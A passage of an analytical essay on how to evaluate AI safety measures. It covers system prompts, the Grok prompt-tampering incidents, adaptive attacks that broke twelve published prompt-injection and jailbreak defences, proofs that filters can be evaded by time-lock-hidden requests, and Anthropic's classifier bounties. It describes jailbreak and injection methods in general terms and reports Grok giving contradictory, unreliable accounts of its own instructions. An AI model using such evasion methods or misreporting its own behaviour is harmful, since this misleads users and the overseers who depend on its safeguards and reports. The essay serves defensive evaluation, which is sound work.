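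An auditor would also need the prompt the company actually uses. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compares the system prompts that Anthropic published for five model releases with leaked versions collected by enthusiasts. The leaked versions were five to eight times as long and gave more space to tools than to safety, while the published ones gave more space to safety. Leaked texts are hard to verify, but most companies publish no system prompts to compare them with.

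### How much a prompt can change

Prompts can greatly alter a model's behaviour, as users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, saw twice in 2025. On 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the version that replies to posts on X. xAI said in a statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), that the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's statistics.

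The person who changed Grok's prompt in May had bypassed xAI's review process, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, the company began publishing Grok's prompts.

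Grok gave contradictory accounts of why it had brought up "white genocide". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* quotes one in which Grok said its prompt had told it to accept the claim as real, but warns that Grok is not a reliable reporter. In another, quoted by the technology site eWeek, Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. Someone who asked Grok only once could not have known whether to believe its answer.

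According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update in July accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's input, and they remained active for 16 hours. During that time Grok posted antisemitic remarks and, as eWeek reported, praised Adolf Hitler. These explanations come from xAI, which had reason to blame a stray instruction rather than a deeper fault in its model. Even so, the behaviour in May started and stopped suddenly, which fits the company's account.

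Grok was harder to repair with a prompt than to damage with one. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct it through the system prompt, and he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model (quoted in Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Days later, xAI edited the prompts of its new model, Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) found a new line instructing it to rely on independent analysis. Anyone could read that line, but they had to question Grok to find out whether it worked.

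There is still a good case for safety prompts. A developer can change a prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and people who cannot program can read it and suggest improvements. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied across three system prompts by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. One of the prompts encouraged tool use, so adding a safety instruction to a neutral prompt would have a smaller effect, but wording still matters. Most users are not attackers, so a reduction in ordinary failures is worth having for so little work, even though attackers have got past published prompting defences.

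### A controlled test of a safety prompt

An author can measure how much a safety prompt reduces failures without much equipment. The following example and its results are invented. A developer has written a 300-word safety prompt for a chatbot. She draws two independent random samples of 200 requests from a large pool of harmful ones. She sends the chatbot one sample without the prompt and the other with it, and counts a failure whenever it gives the harmful help requested. The chatbot fails on 20 requests without the prompt and 8 with it, so the failure rate drops from 10% to 4%.

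Some of this 6-point drop could be luck. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one pair of samples to another, is

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which gives a range of about 1 to 11 points. The prompt probably did reduce failures on requests like these, but the true reduction could be quite small.

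The comparison does not show that the safety rules caused the drop, because any long, formal text at the start of a conversation might make this model more cautious. The developer can check by drawing a third sample of 200 and sending it with a placebo prompt of the same length and tone that covers only politeness and formatting. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar control for a prompt that warned models against false correlations. A reminder of similar length on unrelated matters produced smaller or less consistent changes inside the model than the warning.

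If the chatbot fails on 19 requests with the placebo, its failure rate is 5.5 points lower with the safety prompt, with an interval of about 0.6 to 10.4. That is evidence that the content of the rules matters. If it fails on only 13 with the placebo, the difference is 2.5 points, with an interval of about −2 to 7. In that case the developer might still use her prompt, but she could not credit her rules with the improvement.

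The developer must also count false positives, the harmless requests her chatbot refuses, because a prompt that made it refuse everything would eliminate harmful answers. Schneier and Raghavan similarly note in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* that a model could earn a perfect score on their proposed benchmark for AI agents by stalling or refusing. The developer therefore draws two samples of 400 harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, and sends the chatbot one sample without her prompt and the other with it.

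Gupta and Tanwisuth's study shows why this count matters. They gave 13 models 72 different system prompts and separated two effects that a refusal rate mixes together. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c* means only that it refuses more readily.

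The system prompts mainly changed *c*. When Gupta and Tanwisuth replaced vague safety instructions with explicit ones and added a default for doubtful cases, average *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while *d′* barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. They have less evidence for the strongest models, which they tested on at most 30 requests each because of the cost.

The same formulas apply to the invented example if every response to a harmful request is either a failure or a refusal. Without the prompt, the chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and, say, 12 of the 400 harmless ones, or 3%. With the prompt, it refuses 96% of harmful requests. If the prompt only made the chatbot readier to refuse, *d′* stays the same and *F* should rise to about 8%, or 32 of the 400 harmless requests. If the chatbot refuses only 16 harmless requests, *d′* has risen from about 3.2 to 3.5, which suggests that the prompt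 also helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Before she sends anything, the developer should publish the final prompt, the sample sizes, the scoring rule and a failure condition. For example, her claim might fail if the 95% interval for the advantage over the placebo includes zero, or if the interval for the rise in refusals of harmless requests extends above 5 points. With 19 failures under the placebo and 16 refusals of harmless requests under her prompt, the claim passes, since the refusal interval runs from about −1.5 to 3.5 points. With 32 such refusals, that interval reaches 8 points and the claim fails.

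Committing to one prompt in advance also stops her from picking one that did well by chance. If she tested ten useless prompts separately, each would have about a 2.5% chance of appearing to reduce failures by this standard. The chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

The scorer should not know which prompt produced a response. Gupta and Tanwisuth used an AI judge that saw only the responses, but when a person checked 105 of its labels, the two agreed on 69%. Choosing among six labels is harder than deciding whether a response gave harmful help. But the developer's original result depends on a difference of 12 responses, which a careless scorer could create or erase.

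If the prompt passes, she can claim that, on requests from this pool, this version of the chatbot gave harmful help less often with her prompt than with a placebo, and that any rise in refusals of harmless requests was probably under 5 percentage points. It doesn't matter much that she ran the test herself, because she published the conditions and anyone with the requests can repeat it. The result would not cover other models, long conversations or agents with tools. It also would not cover adaptive attacks, because the test is static.

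## Twelve published defences tested by stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported that they had used adaptive attacks to fully or substantially break all twelve published defences they tested. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The three companies are rivals, and the defences include a Google product, so it would be hard to dismiss the study as one company attacking another's work.

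### The defences and the attackers

The team chose defences from four families:

- **Prompting defences** add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching guard against prompt injection. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) guards against jailbreaks by using a computer search to find a string of text that makes the model refuse harmful requests.
- **Training defences** (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) give the model further training on examples of attacks.
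- **Filters** (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of the model.
- **Secret-knowledge defences** rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model the untrusted material along with a secret word to repeat, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an attack. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a dummy request. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the user's request was probably not the reason, so MELON raises an alarm.

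Four kinds of attacker tested the defences. Each repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. One automated method used calculations from inside the model to choose its revisions, so it needed full access. A second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A third had a language model rewrite the best attempts, using whatever feedback the target system gave. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could see only what the agent did in response to their text.

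For each defence, the team ran only the attacks it thought most likely to succeed, and for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel it used only reinforcement learning. It also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated scores can be misleading. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model found a way to earn high scores unrelated to the strength of the defence.

### Results

The team tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark for AI agents. In each scenario, an agent working on a user's task encounters material containing an attacker's instruction. The static test used one ready-made attack, while the automated search could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The last column gives the share of ordinary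 tasks that Gemini completed, which falls if a defence interferes with legitimate work.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
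| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The contrast is clearest for MELON and PIGuard. The static attack never succeeded against either defence on Gemini, but the search succeeded in most scenarios. Part of this gap arose because the search could try hundreds of times, though real attackers can also try repeatedly.

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and on 100% of harmful goals against Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, they evaded detection every time and redirected the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

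The 1% static rate that Nasr and colleagues give for the prompting defences comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model with a built-in defence. Without Spotlighting, the rate on that model was 5%. Spotlighting barely helped on Gemini, even in the static test.

The team's figure of more than 95% for adaptive attacks on the two prompting defences also varies by model. The search reached at least 95% on three of the four models tested, but on GPT-5 Mini it reached only 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. The paper concludes that prompting defences give no more robustness than an undefended model, which seems too strong for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. If the 80 scenarios with the defence and the 80 without it are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the 28-point difference is

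√(0.75 × 0.25/80 + 0.47 × 0.53/80) ≈ 0.074

which gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 42 points. Spotlighting probably did make this model harder to attack, though an attacker who succeeds in almost half of all scenarios is still a serious problem. The researchers believe that a larger budget would also produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

PIGuard resisted the search better than most defences, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks this much legitimate work will also block some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to produce an acceptable number of false positives. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

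The MELON tests also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. On Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with it, so secrecy gave only a little protection. *MELON* (2025), the developers' own paper, which calls the method a "provable defense" in its subtitle, had already examined 66 attacks that escaped detection, all of one well-known type. In 48 of them, the attack achieved its aim through model behaviour that MELON does not monitor.

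The contestants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Most individual attempts failed, and fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because there were often hundreds of them and only one run of the search. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

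The team did not test "plan-then-execute" systems, in which an agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injected instruction could not have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed. Such systems can handle only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. But they show that a developer can rule out some attacks by design, without having to recognise each attack. The tests also used models from 2025, and the success rates may differ on current ones.

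### Why a static test can mislead an honest author

A static test can give a falsely reassuring result even when it is run honestly. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, reported that their method cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. They tested it on 1,000 documents, all containing variations on one simple attack. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. This is a precise estimate of how often this attack works, but it gives little information about how often a different attack would work, and testing another thousand variations of the same attack would not help.

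Hines and colleagues described three versions of Spotlighting and advised against the simplest, which marks only the beginning and end of the untrusted text. They warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily get around it. The other two versions alter the whole text and did much better in their tests. Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as a method that uses delimiters, so their results seem to apply mainly to the simplest version and do not show how the other two would fare.

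A defence can also pass a static test for a reason its designers did not intend. Developers at Google tested a version of Spotlighting that inserts a special marker throughout an email and warns the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. They expected the markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. But according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the method worked mainly because the markers broke up the wording of the attacks, which made the model less likely to act on them. A model that merely failed to read familiar attacks would score as well on a list of them as one that recognised untrusted text, but only the second should be expected to resist an attack in a different form.

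Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) tried harder to prepare for new attacks. To develop RPO, the defence in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, they repeatedly chose the most effective attack from a set and adjusted their defensive text to resist it. They reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2, and called the defence "resistant to adaptive attacks". On a different set of harmful requests, Nasr and colleagues reached 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with the method that uses the model's internal calculations.

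Zhou and colleagues also offered a mathematical guarantee. Suppose they measure how much RPO reduces the attack success rate on *n* requests. The probability that this measurement overstates the true benefit by at least *ε* is at most

e^(−2*nε*²)

With 100 requests, the chance of overstating the benefit by 10 percentage points or more is at most 14%, and with 500 requests it is below 0.01%. However many requests the test includes, these bounds apply only if the attacker uses the same methods afterwards as in the test.

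A static test can still refute a claim. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) describes an outside test of RPO on Starling-7B, a small model with weaker safety training. Two existing attacks, neither adapted to RPO, succeeded 78% and 98% of the time. This result came more than a year before Nasr and colleagues published theirs, and it should have made readers doubt that RPO would work on other models. Static tests are easy to run, so it makes sense to run them first and discard defences that fail.

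Static tests also need a comparison without the defence. The static attack in the AgentDojo tests never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a 0% success rate on that model is not evidence that a defence works.

### Earlier failures in image recognition

Researchers had already been through a similar cycle with image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. An attacker can make one mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They defeated six completely and one partially, under the threat models the defenders had chosen.

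The seven defences had the same weakness. Standard attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how each small change to a picture would affect the classifier's error. These defences removed the gradient or made it misleading, so the standard attacks failed. Pictures that could fool the classifier still existed, and attackers found them once they had a substitute for the gradient. The researchers who proposed the defences had wrongly taken the failure of the standard attacks as evidence that no such pictures existed.

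The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks on the classifier and train it to label the altered pictures correctly. The best-known version, which creates new attacks throughout training, kept 47% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the claims in its paper.

Researchers then began to test their defences more carefully, and the share who used adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, even though almost all the original researchers had run adaptive tests. Those researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were consistently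 simpler than the ones they had tried. The original researchers acknowledged that the new attacks worked against twelve of the defences, and did not reply about the thirteenth.

Schneier's law applies to adaptive tests too, because an author whose adaptive attack failed may not have found the right one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own. The 2025 study partly overturns this conclusion. One automated search defeated many defences after only minor adjustments, although people still found attacks that it missed.

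*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that one image defence, adversarial training, still holds up against adaptive attacks. However, it works only against the kinds of change it was trained on, makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, and becomes harder to use as models grow. Other defences have mathematical proofs, but these usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

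In image recognition, training models on attacks gave lasting protection only when developers kept searching for new attacks as the model improved, and even then only against attacks of the same kind. Nasr and colleagues see a parallel with the training defences for language models. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers trained models on attacks from a limited set of methods, and the models did not learn to resist others.

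### Whether attackers need unlimited computing power

A developer might object that real attackers lack the computing power that Nasr and colleagues used. The researchers reply that they were testing whether the defences worked, not how hard they were to break. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, but they do not think it deserves similar trust if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

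This answer is too strict for some purposes. If each attack took a day of computing time, many attackers would give up, and a developer could reasonably value that. But the results suggest that most of these defences did not make attacks even that difficult. The contestants needed only a web browser, and when the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. Spotlighting raised the median from 13 to 14 on Gemini. MELON raised it from 58 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini, but that would hardly stop a patient attacker.

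Other evidence also suggests that attacks take few resources. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that bloggers maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while each new defence takes substantial effort. For 22 months, one simple phrase could override the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models.

The attackers' access is a more serious difficulty than their computing power. The automated search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, so it could measure its progress. A commercial service can hide that score and suspend an account that sends dozens of suspicious requests. Williams-King and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, as saying that researchers may have made the problem of securing image classifiers "too difficult to solve" by giving attackers full access. He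 added that securing language models may be even harder.

A developer can therefore reasonably limit its claim to attackers with limited access, as long as it specifies the limits. The best evidence on such attackers comes from the contest, where participants beat every challenge without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. But they could keep submitting attempts, so the contest does not show how well the same defences would work in a service that quickly bans suspicious users.

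### Proofs that filters must miss something

Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter or set of guardrails can stop every attack. In the more careful of two recent arguments, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the cryptographers Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) consider a filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. Most real filters do, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

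Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a version from 1996, the person making the puzzle multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, then picks a number *r* and a difficulty *t*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

which is the remainder after dividing *r*^(2^*t*) by *n*. A solver has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and using more computers does not help because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker knows *p* and *q*, so can first replace 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and reach the same answer much faster.

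The argument then has four steps:

1. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.
2. The attacker disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. Anyone without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.
3. The filter has to accept nearly all harmless prompts, or the product would be useless. It therefore accepts nearly all the disguised prompts as well.
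4. The model solves the puzzle and answers the harmful request.

The third step uses advantage in the same sense as the definition of a secure cipher. Suppose a filter blocks a share *δ* of harmless prompts, and its rates of accepting harmless and disguised prompts can differ by at most *ε*. The filter must then accept at least 1 − *δ* − *ε* of the disguised prompts. If it blocks 1% of harmless prompts and *ε* is negligible, about 99% of the disguised prompts get through.

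The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that there are many different harmless prompts and that the filter cannot use the model's internal workings. Most importantly, it shows only that for some models, every such filter fails. The cryptographers construct a model that carries out the fourth step. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concedes that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". The theorem does not show that any particular commercial model carries out that step.

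Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result by concluding that it should hold for every filter-based system. Ball and colleagues argue more narrowly that a filter imposed from outside has to work whatever model is behind it. This is a problem for a regulator who cannot inspect the model, and Ball and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to its internal workings. It matters less to a developer who can build a filter that uses those workings.

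They prove a second theorem about filters that check a model's answers. It applies even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but only when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. One such answer might be a business plan whose recommendations would quietly exclude certain customers. The researchers acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

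Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments with 1,097 existing jailbreak prompts and two filters from 2024, using models retrained to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts, and ShieldGemma let through 79%. Each filter then checked the models' answers to those prompts. With Llama Guard, 20% to 23% of the original prompts got past both checks, compared with 66% to 71% with ShieldGemma. Two fairly small filters therefore missed many known attacks, which is a weaker finding than the theorem and does not depend on it.

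The other argument comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. He treats a company's guardrails as a checker that tries to prove statements about prompts. His proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits".
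2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could prove the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that tries every blocked prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt.
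4. This program has to store *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, along with a fixed amount of code. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. It therefore prints a prompt that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction.

So, for large enough *n*, there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never prove. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. The unprovable statements concern how long a program must be to print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. The paper even defines the prompts in question as ones that the policy blocks. The theorem would still apply to a filter that rejected everything, though such a filter would let no harmful prompt through.

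Vassilev extends the argument to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, though there are far too many to test. His conclusion about harmful prompts may well be true, but the experiments support it better than this proof does.

Neither argument shows how often a filter would fail in ordinary use, or how much work it would take to find a prompt that gets through. That work matters because even AES would eventually be broken by exhaustive search. NIST notes that Vassilev's proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding new exploits. He recommends that companies keep searching for weaknesses, update their guardrails and limit the damage from successful attacks, until finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

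## Paying outsiders to break Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack one of its safeguards, the Constitutional Classifiers, and has published the results for several versions. The main purpose of the classifiers was to keep Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell them apart. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

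### The bounty and the public demonstration

The first public test was a bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders who report a qualifying flaw. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, these participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

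Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably draws out highly detailed harmful information on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. The bounty was stricter, paying the full $15,000 only for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard, though nine got answers to more than six questions at that level of detail. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

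The prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. A classifier can be hard to get past because it recognises harmful content well, or because it blocks almost anything that looks sensitive. Testing such a strict prototype cannot show which explanation is right.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Sharma and colleagues judged one of the four jailbreaks, from a team of two people, to be universal, another to be borderline, and the remaining two not to be universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

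The two tests involved similar amounts of work, so effort alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. In the bounty, participants submitted a report, learned which answers had passed, and for most of the programme could try once more. In the demonstration, an automatic grader judged each answer immediately, so participants could keep adjusting their attempts. The demonstration also had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and it seems to have used the improved classifiers that refused far less ordinary traffic. Anthropic made all these changes together, and any of them could have affected the outcome. The demonstration does show that its version had a universal jailbreak that two people could find within a week.

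### The January 2026 version

The original classifiers evaluated prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. Anthropic replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. This worked better but required more computation, so the company then tried a two-stage version, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

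In the version published in January 2026, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside Claude as it writes. The probe takes almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Ball and colleagues' first theorem, which is about filters that use little compute, does not apply to the probe because it uses the model's internal workings.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of all four versions, with bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000. The paper classes a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it got answers to at least six of eight questions at half detail, and the table counts one as universal if it got answers to all eight. Compute use is relative to the original design.

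| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest version. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

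The newest version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude, down from 23.7% for the first published version. The improvement in false positives is less clear. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the newest version refused 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. That compares it with an earlier figure of 0.38%, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the newest one.

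The evidence of greater robustness is weaker than it may seem from the number of attempts. At the original design's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce only about one, so finding none is not very surprising. Each bounty also tested a different combination of classifiers and Claude model, and Anthropic changed the prizes and half of the questions.

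The two-stage version shows that an unclaimed prize can be misleading. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Cunningham and colleagues called that version production-grade and said that testing with over 560,000 queries had demonstrated protection against universal jailbreaks. According to a footnote in the later paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders might not otherwise have learned of it.

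### What "no winner" depends on

A company can truthfully report that nobody won its bounty whether the test was hard or easy. So to interpret the result, a reader needs to know which version people attacked, what access they had, what counted as winning, who judged the entries, how much they could earn and whether they could publish.

A result for one version of a classifier may not carry over to the next. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. When Anthropic built the same basic design with an acceptable refusal rate, participants found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates.

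The target should also include the software around the classifier. One report in the first bounty seemed to contain answers to every question, but only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) reach the participant after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair if the claim is only about the classifier, but an attacker could use the same error to get answers.

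The access attackers are given can bias a test in either direction. Anthropic told participants in the first bounty how the system was built, so their failure is more informative than if they had been guessing. Participants in the demonstration had help from a grader, which a real attacker would lack, and someone without expertise can't easily tell whether a model's instructions are correct. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses. A company that hid its design and allowed only a few attempts could also report "no winner", but it would have learned much less.

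The winning condition alone can determine the result. The 2025 paper's definition requires success on the vast majority of questions, but the 2026 paper gives this as "a majority". If the first bounty had required only a majority at half detail, at least nine of the 113 reports would have won. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. It is probably best to publish how many questions each report answered, as Anthropic did, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

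OpenAI's bounties show how much these conditions vary. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt to get answers to five questions. Asking fewer questions of similar difficulty makes the prize easier to win, so an unclaimed prize is stronger evidence that the safeguards work. Forbidding any moderation alert makes the prize harder to win, because a prompt that gets every answer but raises an alert does not qualify.

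Anthropic graded its own tests, with help from language models that compared each answer with those of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the best-scoring reports in the first bounty exploited weaknesses in this grading rather than in the classifiers, so the scores probably overstate how much useful information leaked. In the demonstration, the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results.

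Judging whether a jailbreak was universal left more room for discretion. Four participants in the demonstration obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, but only one used a jailbreak that met Anthropic's definition of universal. Under a slightly stricter ruling, the company could have announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though an attacker can also get dangerous instructions by using several methods.

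Payment affects how hard people try and when they stop. Participants in the first bounty earned their reward once an answer reached half detail, so they had little reason to seek a stronger attack. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three-quarters. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. But OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional flaws in ordinary software security, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). An unclaimed jailbreak prize is weaker evidence if skilled people can earn more elsewhere.

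Outsiders can check the company's account only if participants are free to publish their findings. If participants must keep them confidential, someone whose report the company wrongly rejected cannot show it to other experts. An announcement that nobody won then means that the company judged no entry to be a winner, and outsiders have to trust that judgement.

### Schneier's objections to contests

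In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) argued that a cryptographic product that survives a prize contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never faced a contest. He compared such contests to offering $10,000 to anyone who could break into his home and steal a book. If nobody did, perhaps no competent burglar had heard of the offer, or perhaps one had looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal.

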